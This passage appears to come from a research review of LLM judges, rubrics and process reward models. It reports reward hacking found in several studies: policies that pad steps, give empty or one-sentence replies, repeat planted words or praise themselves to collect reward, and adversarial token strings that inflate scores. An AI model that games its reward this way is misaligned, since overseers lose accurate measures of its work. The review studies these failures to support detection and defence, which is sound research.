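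Only some of the pairs therefore have the misleading appearance. Without seeing the answers, experts wrote a rubric for each instruction, usually with four to six yes-or-no items. Each judge then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the experts' rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
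| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without a rubric, two of the judges scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that they relied on features more common in the worse responses. These figures are a poor guide to how often judges err in ordinary use, because the filters removed the easy pairs.

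The experts' rubrics helped a lot. The judges' own rubrics added 19 points for DeepSeek but only 1.6 to 6.5 for the other six judges, and writing more of them didn't help. Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it sampled, but two items picked at random from the experts' rubric raised it to 75.4%.

When a judge writes its own rubric, the rubric can narrow its attention to the wrong thing. For example, a user typed "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gave no interest rate. The experts' rubric favours a reply that asks for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the calculation, so it favours a reply that calculates a figure from an assumed rate of 3%. On the pairs about safety, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 33.8% to 31.3% with its own rubric but rose to 95.0% with the experts' rubric.

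So Zhang and colleagues' results support the reply for expert-written rubrics, but only weakly for model-written ones, which RubricHub and many other training sets use. Even for the expert-written rubrics, narrowing may not be why they work. They also give the judge information about what the user needed, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Judges also don't always follow a good rubric. In one case, the judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code that the rubric required, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. Grading each criterion separately would prevent this error, but wording can still affect the separate scores. When Gal reworded the abstracts, the AI reviewers also gave higher scores for soundness and significance, although the research was the same.

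### Machine-written sections of scientific papers

Researchers at Meta found a task on which a rubric made the judges' preference more extreme. They announced the result in September 2026, and one of them, Jason Weston, wrote on X that they had "solved the AI slop problem" (Novaknown, *A Potential Solution to AI Slop*, 2026). "Slop" commonly means poor machine-written text. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) published the full account a month later in *Aligning Autoresearch*.

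In one experiment, a model was given well-regarded computer science papers with one section removed, such as the introduction, and wrote a replacement from the rest of the paper. A judge then compared the replacement with the original in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each served as writer and as judge. The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. With a rubric that GPT-5.6 generated for the section, the model's version scored higher every time.

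Length doesn't explain this. According to Novaknown, replacements in early tests were two or three times as long as the originals, but in the main experiment the writers were told to stay within about 15% of the original word count.

Li and colleagues at Meta found that the generated rubrics failed because they listed the particular paper's claims, methods and results, so a section earned more points by mentioning more of them. The machine-written sections mentioned as many as possible, and each became what the researchers call a "mini-paper". The human authors lost points because they had left most of that material for other sections. Experienced physicians scored low on the 1999 checklists for much the same reason.

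The researchers then had a model revise the instructions for generating rubrics, over seven rounds, so that the human sections would score higher than the machine sections. On papers not used in the revisions, the average score for human sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, and the score for machine sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The revised rubrics reward a section for keeping to its purpose and for well-chosen details. They still need a capable judge. In similar tests on stories and Wikipedia articles, the weakest judge preferred the machine's text even when using them.

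All of this assumes that the human originals are better. The revision process took that as given, and the evidence for it is thin. The researchers ran a blind human check, but it compared two machine writers, one trained on the revised rubrics and one untrained. They preferred the trained writer by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. All 38 judgments came from the people who built the method. The results still lend some support to the diagnosis, because the main fault the researchers found in the untrained writer's sections was again the mini-paper.

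An AI judge that prefers machine writing may also be right. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI-written reviews of unpublished papers with reviews by well-paid human experts. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that former journal editors and an AI judge both preferred the AI's reviews in the large majority of cases. Because the editors agreed with the AI judge, King and Worthington could tell that it was not merely favouring machine writing. The equivalent test for Meta's paper sections would be to show the original and the machine's version, unlabelled, to specialists in the field who had no part in the work.

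## Do step-by-step reward models check the logic?

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, which should stop a polished ending from hiding an earlier mistake. This works only if the model has learned to tell false steps from true ones, which depends on its training labels.

### Where the step labels come from

Lightman and colleagues used human labels that stop at the first mistake in each solution. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that later steps are hard to label. For example, if a solution finds that $x$ is 2 when it is 3, the next line may apply valid algebra to the wrong number.

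Many developers estimate step labels instead of paying people for them. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team did this for problems with known answers. The team gave a model a solution up to a given step and had the model finish it eight times. If any attempt reached the known answer, the step counted as correct. Requiring more attempts to succeed made the resulting reward models worse.

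The Qwen team also tried using a language model to judge each step. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) starts from symbolic chains of reasoning in which each step names the rule it applies. Each label then depends only on whether the step is valid given the ones before it, which avoids both guesswork and judges.

An estimate measures the chance of success from a given point. It doesn't establish that the steps so far are correct, since a strong model can recover from a false step and a weak model can fail after correct ones.

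### From step scores to one number

Ranking or rewarding a whole solution requires a single number. Suppose a model must add the multiples of 3 between 1 and 20 and writes the five steps below. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Score from a reward model trained on human labels | Continuations out of 8 that reach the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The multiples run from 3 to 18 | 0.9 | 8 |
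| 2. There are six of them | 0.9 | 8 |
| 3. Their average is (3 + 18)/2 = 10 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 4. Six times 10 is 60 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 5. The answer is 60 | 0.8 | 0 |

Step 3 is false, because the average is 10.5 and the right answer is 63. Steps 4 and 5 follow correctly from it, so they may still score well. In two of the eight continuations from step 3, the model noticed the error and fixed it. Under the Qwen team's rule, that is enough to label the false step correct.

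With the human-label scores, the wrong solution gets 0.8 if we use the last step, 0.1 if we use the minimum and 3.5 if we use the sum. A correct solution in three steps, scoring 0.9 on each, would get 0.9, 0.9 and 2.7. Only the sum ranks the wrong solution higher, because points for easy steps can make up for a false one, as they can in a weighted sum of rubric criteria. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, which gives the wrong solution about 0.05 and acts much like the minimum.

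Training on the sum can favour padding, because restating step 1 five more times, with each copy scored 0.9, raises the sum from 3.5 to 8.0 while the minimum stays at 0.1. Training on the minimum can favour stopping early, because deleting everything after step 1 raises the minimum to 0.9, even though the sum falls to 0.9.

For a reward model trained on estimates, it makes sense to score a solution by its last step, because the estimate there already reflects everything before it. Zhang and colleagues found that this worked best for those models, while taking the minimum or the product of the step scores worked better for models trained on human or judge labels. But scoring by the last step doesn't penalize a solution that reaches the right answer by luck. If a second slip had turned the answer back into 63, the final estimate would be 8 out of 8, and the false average would not lower the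 score.

### Right answers with wrong steps

ProcessBench provides evidence of how often that kind of luck occurs. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models, and experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the earliest mistake in each. They discarded a solution if three out of five annotators couldn't agree, which happened with about 30% of them. In one retained example, the model had to find $n$ between 0 and 180 with $\cos n° = \cos 568°$. It correctly reduced 568° to 208°, then wrote that $\cos\theta = \cos(180° - \theta)$, which lacks a minus sign.

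Among solutions with correct final answers, the share containing a mistake rose steeply with difficulty, from 3.5% for primary-school problems to 18.8% for the MATH set, and to 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of mostly olympiad-level problems. All the models showed the same trend. This is a problem for estimated labels, which rely on a right answer as evidence that the steps before it were sound.

In the ProcessBench test, a model has to find the first mistake in a solution or declare the solution sound. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and on sound ones, so a model that declares every solution sound scores zero. The best publicly available process reward model in the 2024 comparison scored 42.1, and one that the researchers trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that they simply asked to check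 the work, scored 87.9. It could reason about a step before judging it. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that some process reward models now do this too.

The Qwen team then compared sources of labels by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each:

| Source of step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench score | Accuracy when picking one of 8 solutions |
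|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Estimates from continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The order in the last column is the reverse of that in the column before it. The differences in the last column are small, and choosing the most common answer scored higher than all three (66.2%). But picking solutions, a common test of process reward models, is a poor measure of whether they find mistakes, because a model loses no points for accepting a bad step when the answer is right.

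Zhang and colleagues also tested seven process reward models from other developers on solutions with right answers but faulty steps. The models' average rates of finding the mistake across the four problem sets ranged from 10% to 28%. Several models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests they were mostly grading the answer.

The team's own models did much better. The team kept only training examples where the estimates and a judge agreed on the first mistake's location, which was about 40% of the data in one trial. These models found the mistake in 54% and 58% of those cases, and scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench overall. A Qwen model from this family still had the best overall ProcessBench score in a September 2026 comparison, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. So a well-trained process reward model does check the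 logic to some extent, but it misses a large share of the mistakes that an answer check would also miss.

### *Reward Under Attack*

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that none of these tests directly examines how a reward model behaves once something optimises against its score. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) does examine this, using the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter model and two from Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers used the last step's score for Skywork's models because these estimate the chance of success, and the lowest step score for Qwen's because it looks for the first mistake.

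They first had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four kinds of edit changed only the presentation, while the other four damaged the reasoning or its connection to the question. For example, one edit changed the distance to Jeff's work in the question from 3 miles to 8, but the solution still uses 3. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the two larger models.

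| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording barely changed the scores, but the models detected corrupted logic inconsistently. Qwen's model gave the largest possible penalty to some solutions with an unfounded assumption and barely lowered the scores of many others.

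Tiwari and colleagues also conclude that the two models miss different errors, and that Skywork's detects a swapped question while Qwen's does not. But their figures for swapped questions conflict. The text gives Skywork's typical drop as about 0.8, while the averages show a drop of only 0.20, which is smaller than Qwen's. By the averages, Qwen's model reacted more strongly to every edit that made the solution wrong. Skywork's reacted more strongly only when the question was missing, which doesn't make any step false.

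The researchers also searched directly for strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The strings worked far better against the smallest model than against the other two.

One experiment used GRPO to train a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or roughly one problem in 30. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's summary combines these two results when it reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

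The policy trained on Skywork's scores wrote elaborate, flawed reasoning, while the one trained on Qwen's scores wrote only a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no false step, so its minimum step score is perfect.

The researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to problems from the following year's competition to find out how much of the Skywork gain was style. The untrained policy averaged 0.246 on these problems and the trained one 0.641. The reworded solutions averaged 0.472, a drop of 0.169, which is 43% of the 0.395 gain.

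The other 57% survived rewording, but it isn't necessarily better reasoning, since it could include impressive steps that are wrong. Rewording also lowered scores far more here than in the editing test, where Skywork's average fell by 0.02. This may be partly because the editing test used the larger Skywork model, but one would also expect a larger drop if training had found the few phrasings that do affect the score.

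### Do they only detect fluency?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluency and do not verify reasoning. The editing results don't fit this very well. When only the numbers in the question changed, the solution read as smoothly as before, so a pure fluency detector would have given it the same score, but Qwen's average score fell by 0.85. Rewording also didn't affect either model's scores, though this is weaker evidence because GPT-4o's rewording is presumably as fluent as the original. A better test would be to make a correct solution clumsy and see whether its score drops.

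The low accuracy doesn't prove much either. The policy was small, the problems were hard, and the paper describes no comparison run that rewarded correct answers. Such a run might have done no better. In *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model solved 13.3% of the same competition's problems before training on answer checks and 10.0% afterwards, although it trained on other problems.

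The high reward counts against the Skywork model, and a weak policy doesn't explain it. The model is meant to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, and it put that chance above 80% for solutions that were nearly all wrong.

The Qwen model failed differently. It was trained only to find mistakes, not to check whether a solution makes progress, and an empty reply contains no mistakes. This is a serious flaw in a reward, but it is closer to checking too narrowly than to being misled by fluent prose. The problem is not limited to very small policies. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), policies hacked both process reward models tested. Some gave trivial replies, and a policy with 7 billion parameters packed its whole solution into one long step.

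### Five models, different weak points

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, changed solutions in ways that should not affect the score. They added steps that restate earlier ones, reordered steps that don't depend on each other, or inserted phrases like "clearly" and "by definition". The 4,687 solutions covered 1,000 mathematics problems, and about half contained a deliberate mistake. The table shows how well each model's score correlated with correctness, and how much of that correlation each change removed.

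| Model | Correlation before | Lost to added steps | Lost to reordering | Lost to confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |
| General model asked to check the steps | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

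Reordering hurt Math-Shepherd and Skywork most, and extra steps hurt Qwen and DeepSeek most. RLHFlow looks robust only because its score was so weakly related to correctness to begin with. Confident phrases had little effect on any of the models, which is further evidence against the idea that they simply reward a confident manner.

The effect of padding is easy to work out for a reward model that averages its step scores. Adding $m$ steps with average score $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ to a solution of $k$ steps with average $\bar r$ changes the overall score by

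$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r)$$

The five-step solution above averages 0.7. Adding five restatements scored at 0.9 would raise that to 0.8, even though the false step is still there. In the experiment, added steps raised Qwen's score by more than a tenth in 47.6% of solutions. Math-Shepherd gave restatements slightly lower scores than the original steps, so its average score fell a little. It still became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

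Some of the reaction to reordering may have been justified. Three annotators checked 500 of the altered solutions and judged that reordering had broken the reasoning or the answer in about one case in nine. Shihab and colleagues removed the cases that the checks flagged, but people had checked only a sample.

They also tried three simple defences with Math-Shepherd. The most balanced one used the lower of two scores, one from the reward model and one from a general model. It separated altered solutions from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These edits were fixed, but a policy in training would keep looking for whatever worked best.

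### Why DeepSeek left them out of R1

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) sets out the company's reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned reward for steps also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in DeepSeek's words, and has to be retrained as the policy changes. For R1-Zero, the first version, the company used fixed rules that checked the answer and its format.

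The ProcessBench annotation supports the second reason. Doctoral-level experts who had the reference solution couldn't agree on three solutions in ten, so a reward model will struggle too. Reward hacking also occurs with rewards other than step scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek also encountered it with a reward model for helpfulness, and that performance on complex reasoning tasks suffered.

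### Scoring by the weakest step

Cheng and colleagues argue that much of the hacking comes from summing step rewards, the standard method in reinforcement learning. In one of their examples, the opening steps set out a plan and earned high rewards, while the calculation steps contained mistakes and earned low ones. Training on the sum made the planning more likely and the calculation less likely, and the policy drifted towards planning without solving anything.

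Their alternative gives credit according to the worst step. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems and measured its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 39.5% |
| Step scores, summed | about 30% by step 80 |
| Answer checks only | 48.3% |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3% |
| Step scores, minimum, plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

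The summed version collapsed at training step 25. The minimum version matched answer checking with about 30% of the training steps. This improvement counts against the view that process reward models are useless for training.

But using the minimum only delayed the hacking. At about training step 270, true accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to give replies such as "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, much like the policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained on Qwen's scores. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the process reward model alone. Their accuracy figures come from the best version saved during training, and a developer without known answers would have trouble identifying that version.

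Adding some answer checks kept training stable. This combination averaged 53.3% across five benchmarks, but the size of its gain over answer checks alone is less certain than that average suggests. Nearly all of the gain comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5% against 60.0% for answer checks alone. On the other four, it averaged 46.0% against 45.3%. With two other starting models, the combination beat answer checks alone by 3.8 and 2.7 points, and the gains were spread more evenly.

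### Training against a forger

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) tried to make the reward model harder to fool. A generator model alters a correct step and earns a point if the result is wrong but the reward model accepts it. The reward model earns a point for each correct verdict and loses one for each mistake. As the generator's errors become subtler, the reward model trains on harder examples. In a problem about dice, the generator began by miscounting the odd faces and later used a plain average where the problem needed a weighted one.

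The researchers used the reward model to guide four larger models through mathematics problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest rival process reward model, and 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of problems unlike the training data. A plain average of the differences in their published benchmark scores gives a smaller advantage, about 2.3 points overall and 3.1 on JEEBench.

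The results are better where the reward model served as a training reward, which is the harder test. A 12-billion-parameter policy went from 76.8% to 86.8% on a set of MATH problems, compared with 80.0% for a reward based on final answers and 83.0% for the rival. On JEEBench it rose from 43.2% to 58.6%, compared with 48.2% and 51.6%. These are accuracies on problems with known answers, so the policy got better at mathematics, not just at getting high scores from the reward model. They don't show how long the improvement would last with more training, and *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* does not treat adversarial training alone as evidence of robustness.

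The reward model still accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as solutions that used a test for alternating series on a series whose terms don't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the forger rarely produced mistakes of this kind, so the reward model never learned to detect them.

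## When does a judge credit criteria that the answer did not meet?

A judge can misapply a good rubric. One criterion for the warfarin question gives 8 points for listing warning signs that need urgent care. Suppose a reply says only "See a doctor if you feel unwell." A careful doctor would give it no points because it names no warning sign, but a hasty judge might award all 8. This mistake adds a little noise to a test score, but it does more harm in training, because the policy gets rewarded for the vague sentence and learns to write it more often.

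### One judge for training, three for checking

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions with rubrics from RubricHub. A single judge gave the reward in each run. Every 25 training steps, a reference panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) re-graded the model's answers to 300 test questions.

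The training judge's score is the proxy reward, and the panel's score is the reference reward. The panel used the same criteria, weights and grading instructions as the training judge, so any gap between the two scores comes from the judges.

The researchers picked a weak and a strong training judge by comparing candidates' verdicts on the untrained policy's answers with the panel's majority verdict. The table's percentages are out of all criteria.

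| Training judge | Field | Agrees with the panel | Credits what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The strong judge costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still use weak ones.

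Training with the weak judge helped at first. In medicine, the reference reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, so the policy had learned something that the panel rewarded. The reference reward then stalled and ended at 0.36, while the proxy reward kept rising.

### The exploitation rate

To see what the policy was learning at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

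$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}$$

Here $N_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ is a new credit and 0 if not, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the training judge gives 40 new credits of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 26 of them. The exploitation rate is 26/40, or 65%. If a single panel member had accepted 6 of those 26, the rate would be 20/40, or 50%, so disagreement within the panel counts in the training judge's favor.

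Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak judge also began near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 points.

The weak judge can agree with the panel on 83% of criteria and still start with a 39% rate of undeserved credit because most answers miss most criteria. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained policy about 25% of the available points, so an answer meets roughly 25 of every 100 criteria. The weak judge overlooks about 7 of those, credits the other 18, and wrongly credits another 10 that the answer missed. So 10 of its 28 credits, or 36%, are undeserved. The same calculation gives 18% for the strong judge, and both figures are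 close to the observed rates. In science, it gives 43% for the weak judge and 17% for the strong one, well below the observed rates, perhaps because new credits are more doubtful than credits an answer has earned all along.

Some of the rise under the weak judge may come from borderline criteria rather than exploitation. Late in training, when real improvements are scarce, more of the newly credited criteria will be borderline ones whose verdicts flip from one checkpoint to the next, and a strict panel will reject many of those. But these flips can't explain why the proxy reward kept rising after the reference reward stalled.

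Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with rubrics that physicians wrote and GPT-4.1 as the judge. Under the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong judge it reached 0.319 at step 350 and held at about that level. The paper says that the weak-judge policy lost 25% of its gain, but its published scores give 19%. Either way the loss is modest, and it comes from one training run per judge. It still matters to a developer, because the weak judge's own scores gave no sign that training should stop. (The strong judge did not solve everything, since judges who graded without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers even to those of its policies.)

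### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Across the four runs, the whole panel rejected 53,447 new credits given by the training judge. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the explanations from the judge and the panel and wrote a sentence on why the judge had erred. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into three kinds. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of error | Criterion | What the reply says | Share of cases |
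|---|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a compound criterion | Advises against ibuprofen and explains that it raises the risk of bleeding | "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin." | 36.0% |
| The judge treats something implied as stated | Tells the user to ask a pharmacist before taking any new painkiller | "Warfarin interacts with many common medicines." | 34.6% |
| The judge accepts a related topic in place of the precise claim | States that ibuprofen can cause bleeding in the stomach | "Ibuprofen can upset your stomach." | 29.4% |

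These errors are not equally serious. A sensible patient might work out the second point without being told, but a patient who expects an upset stomach may ignore signs of stomach bleeding.

The grading instructions already required every judge to reject a criterion unless the answer met all of it. They made an exception for lists that followed words like "such as" or "including", where one example was enough. This exception is reasonable, but it left the judge to decide whether a list gave requirements or examples.

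The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were almost the same for both. The proportions also hardly changed during training or between medicine and science. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore attribute the errors to fundamental limits of checking text against a rubric rather than to the weaknesses of one model. They may be right, but both judges used the same rubrics, and any judge will make errors on compound criteria if the rubric is full of them. The same two models also explained and sorted all the errors, and their tendencies could make the proportions look more stable than they are.

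Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of the second kind in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*. They replaced students' science answers with fixed strings, such as the single word "solution", and asked an older open model, Qwen 2.5-72B, to grade them. The model rejected more than 90% of these fake answers. In some of the remaining cases, it credited the student with the justification from the reference answer in its instructions.

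### Naming a mistake and giving the marks anyway

A judge can also find the mistake in an answer and still award the points. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 handwritten exam solutions from high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems. Experts marked each solution against a step-by-step scheme. Four language models then marked the same solutions, using the scheme and the reference answer.

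In one solution, the student had to simplify a trigonometric function and replaced $2\sin x\cos x$ with $2\sin 2x$ instead of $\sin 2x$. Everything after that line dealt with the wrong function, and the expert gave the solution 2 marks out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro labeled the slip a "Major Error" but gave the solution 11 marks, with full or partial credit for the later parts on the grounds that the student's logic still held.

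In another case, a student had to show that a sequence was geometric, meaning that each term is the same multiple of the one before. The student checked only the first three terms and later made a mistake in a sum. Gemini noted both faults but gave 10 marks, while the expert gave 5.

The scheme didn't allow Gemini's marking of the first solution, though many teachers do give marks for correct work that follows from an earlier slip. The scheme was clear enough to follow. When a second person marked 50 of the solutions, the two human marks were identical in 82% of cases and never differed by 2 or more. The best model matched the expert exactly in 38% of cases and was off by at least 2 marks in 26%. Telling Gemini to verify the work before scoring raised its share of these large errors from 29% to 35%.

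These figures overstate the problem for judges that grade other models. When grading language models' solutions to the same 14 problems, Gemini matched the experts in 68% of cases and was off by 2 or more in only 13%. Mao and colleagues suggest that students make more varied and surprising mistakes than models do. A policy in training could start to make such mistakes too, because it may drift towards answers unlike those the judge has seen.

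Judges are sometimes stricter than people. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested judges on nine collections of human-graded answers. Seven of the collections used graded scales, and on six of those every language-model judge gave lower marks on average than the human raters. Human raters may follow unwritten conventions, such as forgiving small errors in a learner's essay. For training, though, the average matters less than whether a policy can learn to trigger the judge's generous errors, since a judge that is too strict overall can still reward a particular vague sentence every time.

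### The same rule in a longer list

Mahmoud and colleagues had their judges grade all of a question's criteria at once. RubricHub's medical questions average more than 30 criteria, so it matters whether a judge reads a criterion differently when given many others with it.

In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (November 2026) had six judge models check 500 chatbot exchanges against 57 rules from the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. The judges checked the exchanges once with each rule alone and once with the full list. For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, the verdicts differed by more than chance would explain. In nearly all these cases, the judge found fewer violations when the rule was part of the list.

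In one exchange, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot replies that melatonin is generally considered safe and that it would try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when given all 57 rules.

The researchers also checked whether a judge's verdict on a whole list of rules agreed with its separate verdicts on each rule. A list counts as violated if any one rule is. The share of exchanges with a contradiction rose from roughly 10–30% for lists of two rules to 40–80% for all 57. Part of that rise is expected because longer lists give more chances for a false alarm. If a judge raises a false alarm on 2% of rules when it sees them one at a time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 57 is $1 - 0.98^{57}$, or 68%. The rule-by-rule comparison is better evidence of leniency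 because false alarms don't accumulate in it.

Neither comparison shows which verdict is correct, because the rules come with no agreed answers. Some of the largest shifts were on style rules, such as "Be creative" and "Be warm". A judge given only "Be creative" may well fault a plain, correct answer that needed no creativity, and the longer list may correct that mistake. Reasonable people could disagree about another exchange, in which a passenger who has been drinking asks whether to take over from a much drunker driver, and the chatbot answers yes. GPT-OSS-120B marked this as encouraging illegal behaviour when it checked that rule alone, but marked the advice as safe when it had the full list.

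The change is harder to excuse when a rule is meant to be absolute. All six judges were also more lenient about a rule on staying within an agreed scope of action and another on preventing imminent harm. Having the judge first write a verdict on every rule reduced the contradictions for three judges but increased them for two.

How much this affects ordinary rubrics is uncertain. Liao and colleagues tested prohibitions, which work like absence-based criteria, so a lenient judge in their tests is one that misses a fault. RubricHub's criteria are mostly presence-based. When Mahmoud and colleagues had judges grade medical criteria one at a time instead of all together, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 points, so the length of the list may not matter much for presence-based criteria.

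### Planting a bias to see when hacking begins

It is hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit an ordinary judge's errors, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting the error themselves. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against the rubric and a second checks only for a chosen feature, which adds a bonus of 0.5 if present. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

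The researchers used Qwen3-4B as the policy and tested four features on both instruction-following tasks and HealthBench: certain words, warm closing phrases, praise of the answer itself, and a rigid three-part layout. They counted hacking as having begun when the average bonus had passed one threshold and, at the same time, the share of the highest-scoring answers containing the feature had passed another. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the starting step that came up most often.

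Six of the eight runs ended in hacking. In one of them, the policy packed its answers with the word "empower". The other two runs showed no hacking. One involved closing phrases on the instruction tasks, and the other involved the three-part layout on HealthBench. Possibly the policy seldom produced those features and so had little chance to learn that they raised its reward.

| Training task and planted bias | Hacking begins at step | Odds ratio | Test score after training |
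|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, no bias | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, three-part layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench, no bias | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench, closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

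The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. Hacking generally began earlier where the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy learning to do the task well also picks up features that tend to accompany good answers, and so finds the bonus sooner. If so, the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued should be easy for a policy to find, because good answers often contain a sentence on roughly the right topic.

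Hacking usually spread fast once it began. The exception was the three-part layout, which the policy produced in only 66% of attempts even when told to use it, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on the instruction test and 42.8 on HealthBench. All three hacked instruction policies scored lower after training. On HealthBench, the policies that exploited certain words and closing phrases still improved a little, but the one that praised itself lost nearly 7 points.

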